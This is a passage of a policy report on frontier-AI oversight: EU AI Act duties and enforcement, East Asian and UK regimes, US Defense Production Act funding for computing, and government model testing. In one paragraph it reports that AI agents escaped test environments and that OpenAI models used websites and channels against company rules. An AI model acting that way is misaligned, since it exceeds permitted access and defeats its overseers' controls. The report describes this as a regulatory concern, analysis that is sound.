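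The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### The threshold and the two-week notice

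The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under the Act's preamble, this total includes initial training, later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

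The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A developer usually learns this before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell developers to estimate total training compute before they start the main training run. According to PPC Land (2025), which reproduces the guidelines, the notice need only contain the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer reached it.

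BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that the guidelines also explain how to estimate training compute. A developer can calculate it from the speed and running time of its chips, or from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Officials who doubt a reported figure can ask for both calculations and compare the results.

A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep checking. Suppose it plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and later decides to add 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, and the two weeks start from that decision.

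The developer can argue in its notice that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. It must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the best models. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model harmless, since it regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk. The strict duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the argument. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially.

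The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that ignores them would probably end up in a dispute with it.

### A run of 5 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer reserves 50,000 chips on 1 March 2027 for a run that will start on 1 April, and plans to release the model in Europe on 1 July. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The run therefore takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 5 × 10^25 operations. The calculation from parameters and tokens gives almost the same total if the model has 400 billion parameters and is trained on 21 trillion tokens.

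| Date in 2027 | Event | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | It reserves the chips | A notice to the Commission by mid-March |
| 1 April | Training starts | Under the guidelines, risk assessment and security from this point |
| 6 April | The run passes 10^25 operations | The full systemic-risk duties, if it has not already begun them |
| 29 April | Training ends | Continuing evaluation of the model |
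| 1 July | The model goes on sale in Europe | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| After release | A serious incident occurs | A report to the AI Office without undue delay |

The Commission would know about the run two weeks before it began. The run is half the size that triggers California's and New York's laws and that would have triggered BIS's proposed rule, so none of them would require the developer to report it. However, a developer that planned to offer the model only in the United States would not have to tell the Commission anything, although the guidelines also cover some internal uses, such as running a model behind a service that Europeans buy.

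If another company fine-tuned this model with more than a third of the original computation (about 1.7 × 10^25 operations), the Commission would also treat that company as a provider, responsible for the modified version. The company would have to document only its changes and the new training data.

### Standing documents and requests for information

Article 53 requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, covering the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy use. The developer must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess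 does not count, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

Developers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, including through red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. A company is therefore less likely to tell a European regulator that it has no results because it never ran the test, an answer the 2023 American order allowed. Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet these duties. A company that has not signed must explain to the Commission why its own methods are adequate.

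Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, Commission officials can request the documentation and anything else they need to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines. The Scientific Panel can prompt a request if it needs information for its own work. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes the panel as a group of 60 independent experts and also mentions a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

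Article 91 applies only to developers. It lets Commission officials ask a developer which machines it used, but it does not let them ask the cloud company that owns those machines, or ask about an idle cluster. Section 705 of the US Defense Production Act is stronger in both cases.

### Access to the model itself

If the documents are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the office to request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The office can use its own staff or appoint outside experts.

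Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, for access to the machines that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. Evaluators can have as much access as the company's own employees, and the company must not slow or restrict the connection in a way that spoils the test. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

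The company may also have to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the test questions might train its model to pass the test, or learn which dangers most worried the officials. But without logs, the company has less evidence if it later argues that the test was unfair.

Outside experts must be independent of the developer. The Commission looks at shared ownership and staff, and at any contracts the expert has had with this or another developer in the previous 12 months. The contract check could exclude many of the people best qualified to test frontier models, since developers are the main customers for such tests. But the Commission only has to consider the contracts, so it could still appoint someone who had worked for a rival developer.

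A developer might object that the Act mentions source code but not weights, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend the power EU legislators granted. The Commission can answer that "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include weights, and that some dangerous capabilities are hard to find through an ordinary interface. No court has decided the point. Even so, European officials have an express power to test a model, while American officials would have to infer one from the words "premises or property".

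### Corrective measures and fines

*Article 93* lets the European Commission require a developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the developer offers its own remedy during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make that remedy binding and end the matter.

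Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. This power resembles the provisional order in the FRONTIER Act. It may also be the part of the regulation most vulnerable to legal challenge. The AI Act told the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations, and safeguards for proceedings about fines, and a developer could argue that a power to block a model is neither.

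Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas the maximum fine for ignoring a DPA survey is $10,000. The Commission can impose a fine if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, refuses access to a model, disobeys a corrective measure, fails to answer a request for information, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

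The company has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence. It can see the documents the Commission relies on. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted. The file may include a competitor's secrets, which they may not share with their client. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, which the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

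### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says it may use formal powers where those dialogues are not sufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the Commission's choices in the first months would determine whether companies took the code of practice seriously.

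The AI Office sent its first formal requests within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, so he may have seen the requests himself.

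Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first set concerned security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The Commission asked them for the summaries and an account of how they complied with copyright law.

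The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could cause a dispute over whether developers must answer them. For AI systems, as opposed to models, the amended Act lets a company ignore a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, doesn't treat simple requests differently. Under it, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 provides a fine for failing to do so. Mondaq accordingly treats the letters as binding. A developer that ignored a letter because of its title would be taking a large risk.

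In mid-September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reported that the Commission had sent formal requests to several companies after AI agents escaped their test environments. The Commission was concerned, among other things, that OpenAI models had used websites and communication channels against the company's rules. It is unclear whether these were new requests or the security letters from August. The Commission also said it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

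By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had carried out a compulsory evaluation, imposed a fine under Article 101 or faced a court challenge to a request. The first letters show that it is willing to ask questions, but its power to access a model and test it is still unproven. Four months is a short time for a process that starts with letters and deadlines.

Officials may obtain more information by investigating a product instead of the model inside it. Mondaq explains that the AI Office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. In those cases it can interview people and inspect the company's premises. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention these powers for models.

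### Dangerous models below the threshold

Pinsent Masons asked how DeepSeek affects the relevance of the European threshold. The base model for DeepSeek's R1 probably took only about a third of 10^25 operations to train, so it would have fallen below both this threshold and the American one. The threshold can also be too broad. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations may be among the best in one year and unremarkable two years later, but its developer still has to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption.

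The Act addresses both complaints. The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, although the threshold was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the computation used for training. The European Commission also lists tested capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The developer of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

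This makes the European threshold more defensible than a fixed line. A model can be dangerous because millions of people use it or because it can operate other software, and the Commission can take both into account. Under BIS's proposed rule, American officials would have had to amend the rule to cover a smaller model.

But designation works only if officials know which model to examine. Under the guidelines, only computation triggers the duty to notify, so a developer with an unusually capable small model need not report it, and the Commission or the panel has to notice it themselves. That will often happen after release, when the most useful time to intervene has passed. Open-source models are the hardest case, because a developer below the threshold may not have to keep the technical documentation that would reveal the problem, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have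 downloaded.

The threshold is still a sensible way to decide who has to report first, but it is much less suitable for deciding which models are safe. The Act lets the Commission make those two decisions separately. There is no sign that it has yet designated a model on grounds other than the threshold, and it will need good evaluators to do so convincingly.

### Britain, South Korea, Japan and China

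The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, sometimes before release, but has no statutory power to demand a model or information about one, so a developer can refuse, limit access or set the timetable. In July 2024 the government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but has not put them into law. Parliament has already given a regulator stronger powers over online services. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a social network or search engine to let it watch a test of the service's algorithms in real time. Parliament could give the institute a similar power over models.

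South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duty covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet other conditions, so the run of 5 × 10^25 operations would not be covered. The developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. If the ministry finds or suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send officials to the company's premises and order it to correct or stop the violation. The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised at least a year without fines, so a large foreign developer would probably worry more about such an order than about a fine.

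Japan's 2025 AI law directs the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law has no penalty for those that do not. Officials can ask a developer about its model, but they cannot use this law to compel an answer. They can publicly criticise a refusal, which may be effective against a company that values its reputation in Japan.

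In China, the duty depends on whether a company offers generative AI to the public. Since August 2023, companies that do, and whose services could influence public opinion, have had to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. During an inspection, they must explain the source, size and type of their training data, how they labelled the data and how their algorithms work, and give officials technical help. In practice, the authorities test models before approving a public launch, so they can learn a great deal about a product.

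Much of that testing concerns political content, and a model that passes may still help someone attack a computer network. The 2023 rules also exclude AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore train a very large model for internal use without filing it under these rules, but would need approval for a small public chatbot.

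## Paying for computing capacity

Governments can also pay for computing, or for the factories and power plants it depends on. Title III of the DPA provides this power, which Congress designed for products that are needed for national defense and that industry will not supply in time. Officials do not appear to have announced any Title III award for AI chips or a data centre. Other American programmes, Britain and the European Union have all put much more money into computing.

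### Loans, guarantees and purchases

Under section 301, the government can guarantee a private loan, promising to repay the lender if the borrower does not. Under section 302, it can lend the money itself. In both cases, Congress must first appropriate the expected cost and limit the total lending. That cost is much smaller than the loans. For example, if officials expect to lose 10% of what they lend, an appropriation of $100 million supports $1 billion of loans.

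Section 303 covers purchases and purchase commitments, in which the government promises to buy an agreed quantity later. Such a promise can persuade a bank to finance a factory before it has other customers. Congress allowed these arrangements to run for up to ten years. Section 303 also covers developing production capabilities and quickly moving new technology from commercial research to defense, a purpose that fits AI well. The government can install its own equipment in a private industrial facility. If a data centre counts as one, officials could buy chips and run them inside a company's building.

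The power to pay subsidies covers only domestically produced materials, and only when price ceilings or a temporary rise in transport costs threaten supply. A grant to a data centre would have to rely on the broader wording about production capabilities.

### The President's findings and the $50 million limit

Before the government signs a contract under section 303, the President must determine in writing that:

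- the industrial resource, material or critical technology item is essential to national defense;
- American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without his action;
- the proposed action is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

A loan guarantee requires similar findings and some like those a bank would make before lending. The borrower must be unable to get credit on reasonable terms, must seem likely to repay, and must offer security worth at least 20% of the loan. The statute waives these findings during a national emergency, but for direct loans it requires them only during one, which may be a drafting mistake.

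The President must also notify the two banking committees of the shortfall before acting under section 303. If total spending on one shortfall would exceed $50 million, the government has to wait 30 days after notifying the committees, and for an industrial resource it also needs an act of Congress. The limit covers all awards for the same shortfall, so if officials had already spent $40 million on a shortage of transformers, a further award of $15 million would exceed it. Loans and guarantees above the limit require only the notice and the 30-day wait.

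The President can waive the findings and limits for section 303 during a national emergency, or if he personally determines that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. The Congressional Research Service found that Presidents have used this waiver fairly regularly. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Expansion of Productive Capacity and Supply* (2023) record that Congress itself suspended the limits in 2020 because of the pandemic, lifting the requirement for an act of Congress for two years and the notice and waiting period for one.

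The waiver covers paragraphs (1) to (6) of section 303(a), but its effect on paragraph (1) is unclear because that paragraph is the source of the President's power to spend. The sensible reading is that he can waive the conditions but must still choose from the kinds of action that Congress listed. Otherwise, he could spend the money on almost anything in an emergency.

### The DPA Fund

The DPA Fund, a Treasury account, holds the money for Title III and receives the proceeds when the government resells what it bought. The money does not expire unless Congress sets a date. At the end of each fiscal year, the Fund can carry over no more than $750 million, not counting that year's appropriations and money already committed.

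Neenan and Nicastro show that Congress gave the Fund only between about $52 million and $224 million a year from fiscal 2013 to 2018. Since fiscal 2020, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities: $10 billion in the pandemic law of 2021, $1 billion in the first large pandemic law in 2020, $600 million in a law on Ukraine, $500 million in the Inflation Reduction Act and $1 billion in the 2025 budget law. These five sums alone add up to $13.1 billion, so the total including annual defence appropriations is probably higher.

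For fiscal 2027 the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion, more than twice that total in a single year. The largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. None of these items is for AI computing, but together they make up less than two-thirds of the request.

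### Chips, a data centre and its power plant

Section 303 lets the government buy an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item". Industrial resources are the materials, services, processes or manufacturing equipment needed for "an efficient and modern national defense industrial base". A critical technology item is a material that uses or derives from a critical technology, which includes any technology the President designates as essential to national defense. "Materials" covers components and finished products as well as raw materials.

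AI chips for government use easily fit these definitions, because a chip is a product and the President could designate AI computing as a critical technology. The condition on where the chips are made is harder to meet. Title III money must go to "domestic sources", which for a critical technology item means companies that do substantially all the contracted work in the United States or Canada, or sometimes in Britain or Australia. They must also buy substantially all their components from such companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began producing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins several pieces of silicon into one working unit. Title III is therefore better suited to building an American packaging plant than to buying off-the-shelf chips.

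In 2023 President Biden made a Title III determination covering printed circuit boards and advanced packaging. The Defense Department's awards for circuit boards and related parts are probably the closest Title III has come to funding AI hardware, but they were for military electronics in general.

A private data centre is a more difficult case because the Act defines buildings as "facilities", which section 303 does not list among the things the government can buy. But computing time is a service, the definition of services includes the construction of facilities, and section 303 allows the government to help expand privately owned facilities. On that basis, a data centre that trained models for the armed forces would probably qualify, but officials would struggle to explain why the defense industrial base needed one that mainly ran a consumer chatbot.

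Officials would also have to find that industry could not provide the capacity in time. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced a $100 billion private investment in an AI campus at Paducah, Kentucky, which is strong evidence that industry can. But *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub* (Kimani, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase had trouble selling on $38 billion of construction debt for data centres in the Stargate project, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Investors wanted a higher return, and banks eventually sold the debt at a discount. A developer could cite this to support a loan guarantee. Officials could reply that credit was still available, and that its high price reflected a real risk of loss.

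The power plant is the easiest of the three to justify. Energy production is part of the definition of national defense, and Title I designates energy as a strategic and critical material. Neenan and Nicastro say this designation allows the government to use Title III for energy policy. Officials could therefore pay for a power plant without proving that AI matters to defense. A plant that served only one commercial data centre would be harder to call essential, but the government could argue that the plant kept the data centre from drawing power that military bases and factories needed.

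### The energy awards of 2026

President Trump made five determinations under section 303 on 20 April 2026. Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* lists their subjects as coal and baseload power, large-scale energy infrastructure, grid equipment, petroleum, and natural gas. All five rely on the national energy emergency he declared on his first day in office. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026), the determinations also waive the requirements of section 303(a), so the $50 million limit does not apply.

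In the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-08* (2026), on coal, Trump found that without enough coal power the country would lack stable electricity for defense installations, industrial growth and technologies with high energy demand, "such as artificial intelligence". The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), on infrastructure, is the broadest. It covers site acquisition, permitting and early-stage financing for "energy and energy-related infrastructure", which could include a substation beside a data centre but probably not the data centre itself. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), on the grid, covers transformers, transmission lines and the materials they need. A better supply of these would help companies connecting data centres to the grid, but also everyone else who needs them.

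The determinations did not allocate any money. ENR's *Trump taps Defense Production Act to address grid equipment, energy project bottlenecks* contrasted them with President Biden's heat pump programme, which had a defined budget of $250 million. The money came from the $1 billion in the 2025 budget law, which remains available until 30 September 2027. By late October 2026 the Energy Department had announced plans for up to $742 million:

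| Date in 2026 | Project | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Twelve projects at 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
| 4 June | A terminal in Oakland, California, to export coal | $75 million |
| 8 October | Oil refineries | $150 million |
| Mid-October | Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| 19 October | A gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

The June figures come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*, and the refinery figure comes from its *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The other two figures come from Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

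On 22 October Trump made another determination on petroleum, covering production, refining, pipelines and the storage of liquid fuels. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* linked it to the surge in fuel prices since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February. The determination named no projects. Because the April determinations already covered petroleum, it is unclear how much new spending this one allowed.

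Some of this money may help to power AI, but only indirectly. The coal plants and power lines will supply grids that also serve data centres. The Oakland terminal will export coal, and the refineries make fuel. None of the announced awards appears to be for a power plant dedicated to a data centre. The added power is also modest. The power lines in Virginia and West Virginia should add about 290 megawatts of capacity, while the Paducah data centres alone would need 1,800 megawatts.

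### Other federal money

In September 2026 the Energy Department chose 31 grid projects for $1.9 billion in grants under the 2021 infrastructure law, which is separate from the DPA. Recipients will add $3.35 billion. TechRadar's *US government reveals $5.25 billion spending on boosting national grid* found that only three project summaries named AI or data centres, and those projects made up about 7% of the total value. Four state-led projects for "new large loads", a category that includes data centres and factories, made up half of it. Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, reports that the department turned to the DPA for more grid work as the infrastructure grants were running out.

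The department's loan office has about $250 billion to lend, according to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects Favored by Trump*. That is 250 times the DPA's energy money. In November 2025 the office lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years to match what its data centres use. This loan links federal money to AI's power supply much more directly than any of the DPA awards do.

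The department can also provide land, and in July 2025 it chose four of its sites for data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Paducah. *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) describes the use of federal land and national laboratories as part of a wider push to power data centres. At Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant, the government is contributing the site and private investors are supplying $100 billion. Brookfield will build the data centres there, and NextEra will build gas generation and batteries.

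The laboratories are also getting their own computers. In October 2025 the Energy Department and the chip company AMD announced a $1 billion partnership for two machines at Oak Ridge. AMD and its partners were to contribute equipment and money, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, including up to $6.6 billion in grants for TSMC's Arizona plants and up to $7.9 billion for Intel. In August 2025 the government used Intel's unpaid grants and money from a related defence programme to buy $8.9 billion of Intel shares, about 10% of the company. This funding increases the general supply of chips but does not give the government or researchers computing time.

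Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025 on data centres came closest to offering them direct financial help. It told the Commerce Secretary to start an initiative that could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. A data centre could qualify if it needed more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, or if its sponsor had committed at least $500 million. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, so the initiative depends on programmes that Congress has already funded. It is unclear how much support companies have received through it.

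### Public computers for researchers

Most of this support goes to companies, but the National AI Research Resource gives computing time to university researchers, who cannot afford to rent thousands of chips. The National Science Foundation began it as a pilot in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 private partners. Microsoft contributed $20 million in computing credits, and Nvidia contributed technology worth $30 million. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme. That money would pay for coordination but not for a large new computer.

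California is planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but has not yet built it. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, created a group to design the cluster, preferably as part of the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027. The law set no budget, and even the planning depends on an appropriation. New York has gone further with Empire AI, a computing centre in Buffalo for universities, which began with more than $400 million in public and private commitments.

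The British government set aside £300 million in 2023 for the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, the machine would take about 17 months to reach 10^26 operations. It is useful for research but too small to complete a training run of that size in a practical time. In 2025 ministers promised about £1 billion more to increase the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030. They also revived plans for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, at a cost of up to £750 million, after cancelling an earlier version in 2024.

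The European Union has the largest plans. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. One gigafactory would roughly match the cluster threshold in the 2023 American order. Much of the money is meant to come from private investors. Under the Commission's proposal of July 2025, the EU would pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's capital cost and the host countries at least as much. By June 2025 companies and governments had expressed interest in building at 60 sites but had made no firm commitments.

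| Programme | Sum | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPA energy money, United States | $1 billion | Power, coal, oil and gas companies |
| CHIPS Act manufacturing incentives | $39 billion | Chip makers |
| National AI Research Resource operations centre | Up to $35 million | University researchers |
| CalCompute | No sum set in SB 53 | Researchers in California |
| UK AI Research Resource | £300 million, then about £1 billion | Researchers and smaller companies |
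| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion planned, partly private | Companies and researchers |

When a public body owns the computer, officials also get information without demanding it. Researchers normally have to describe their projects when they apply for computing time, and the operator knows how many chips each project uses. A government that owned a computer large enough for frontier training would know about every large run on it.

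### How funding terms can require reports

A government can get similar information by contract when it pays a private company. The President can make Title III loans and purchases on terms he considers necessary, so he could require a company that accepts money for a data centre to report its training runs, model tests and large customers. Officials could define these duties more precisely than under section 705, and could also ask for new tests. The company's consent would remove most doubts about whether the DPA authorises standing reports.

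Recipients of CHIPS Act awards already work under conditions of this kind. For ten years they cannot significantly expand advanced chip production in China, and they must tell the Commerce Department about certain planned transactions there. The government can take back the money if they break the agreement. In the September grid programme, the Energy Department can redirect or stop the money at set checkpoints, so recipients have a strong reason to show what they have done. A recipient that knowingly lies to keep its money can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, which is a much greater risk than the fine under section 705.

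President Biden planned to use federal land in the same way. His January 2025 order would have offered sites to AI developers and required them to evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there. Trump revoked it in his July 2025 order. The Energy Department could still put reporting terms in its leases for Paducah and the other sites.

Officials also have to ask for the information when they negotiate. In the Intel deal, the government agreed to take no board seat and no special information rights, so it may know less about Intel than a lender would. It also gave up its right to recover $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid.

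The Constitution limits the conditions the government can attach to funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups fighting HIV to adopt its views on prostitution in return for funding. Congress can define what its money pays for but cannot use it to control speech outside the funded programme. The government could almost certainly require a company to report what happens in a subsidised data centre. A duty to report on every model the company trains anywhere would be more open to challenge, although requiring factual reports is less intrusive than requiring an opinion.

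Funding terms still bind only the companies that take the money, and a developer with plenty of private capital might refuse government funding to keep its plans secret.

### H.R. 7688 and the criticisms of Title III

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would change who controls the money and how much they can spend. It would give more power to the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials that now mainly reports on Title I.

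| Subject | Present law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings under section 303 | The President | A member of the Committee |
| Manager of the DPA Fund | The Secretary of Defense | The Secretary of the Treasury |
| Threshold for advance notice | $50 million per shortfall | $100 million per shortfall |
| Act of Congress above the threshold | Required for industrial resources, unless waived | Not required |
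| Waiver of findings and notice | Available | Removed |
| Maximum balance carried over | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Government share in a company | Not mentioned | Less than 15% |

The changes to the threshold and the waiver would partly offset each other. Congress would no longer have to approve large projects, but officials could not use an emergency to skip findings or notice. In practice, this could make the use of Title III more transparent, because Presidents now often waive the approval requirement.

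The bill does not make AI computing a purpose of Title III. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to consider AI, semiconductors and other fields, and to study how they could help fill gaps in supply. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer under section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000, and end the annual report on arms offsets, which is one of the better precedents for a standing duty to report under the DPA.

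Critics of the 2026 energy awards have accused the administration of favouritism. Roll Call reported that several announcements in October supported projects favoured by Republicans in contested races. Representative Mike Lawler, who was in a toss-up race, appeared at the announcement of the gas pipeline money. Vice President Vance announced support for a Texas refinery while campaigning for the Republican Senate candidate there. The administration can reply that each project fits a determination it had already published, and that shortages of power and fuel are real. The timing suggests that politics affected the announcements, but does not prove that politics decided who got the money.

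Congress made such suspicions more likely by giving the department $1 billion without saying how to choose projects. Congress also left out directions to comply with budget rules, and the waiver then removed the duty to justify each shortfall. H.R. 7688 would bar awards to companies in which the President, Vice President, committee members or their close relatives hold at least 20%. It would also require a public record of how agencies use the Act. Neither provision would stop an administration from choosing a project because it is in a politically useful district.

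A second criticism is that Title III distorts markets. A subsidy can keep an uneconomic plant open, or pay a company for something it was going to build anyway. KSL's *Energy Department will spend $2B to squeeze more electricity* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright did not know whether the projects funded by the September grid grants would have gone ahead without federal money. He said many recipients had been considering them but had not "quite pulled the trigger". Defenders of the DPA argue that markets do not supply enough of what the country needs in an emergency, because customers rarely pay in advance for spare capacity. That argument is stronger for rare minerals and transformers than for commercial data centres, which private investors are already building. The case for publicly funding academic computing does not depend on an emergency, because much useful research has no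 commercial customer.

Equity stakes have drawn criticism from members of both parties, and some support. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, which positioned it to become the company's largest shareholder. The company said the department had relied on section 303. That section does not mention shares, so officials have to argue that buying them helps develop production capabilities. Supporters of the deal can argue that taxpayers should share in the profits if they take the risk. H.R. 7688 would allow stakes below 15%, but only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and it would require the government to sell as soon as commercially feasible.

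The bill's limits would not apply to the Intel stake, which was not funded with DPA money. The Commerce Department arranged that investment and also controls chip exports by Intel and its competitors, which is a difficult mix of roles. A similar stake in an AI developer would create a conflict over safety, because the government would profit from sales of a model whose release its own testers might want to delay.

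## Testing models: access by agreement, and who pays

Section 705 of the DPA probably does not let officials order a new test of a model, so the United States government mostly tests frontier models with the developers' consent. The main civilian tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's agency for codebreaking and electronic intelligence, has taken the lead in testing models for cyber capabilities.

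### The Commerce Department's agreements since 2024

The Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its main job stayed more or less the same (FedScoop, *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*). The centre took its present name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed.

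The first agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024, let the institute test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. The Congressional Research Service adds that the institute was to have access after release as well, but that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out some frontier developers. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that xAI had signed an agreement by March 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, was then leading a campaign to shrink the federal government, and the institute's staff were expecting cuts.

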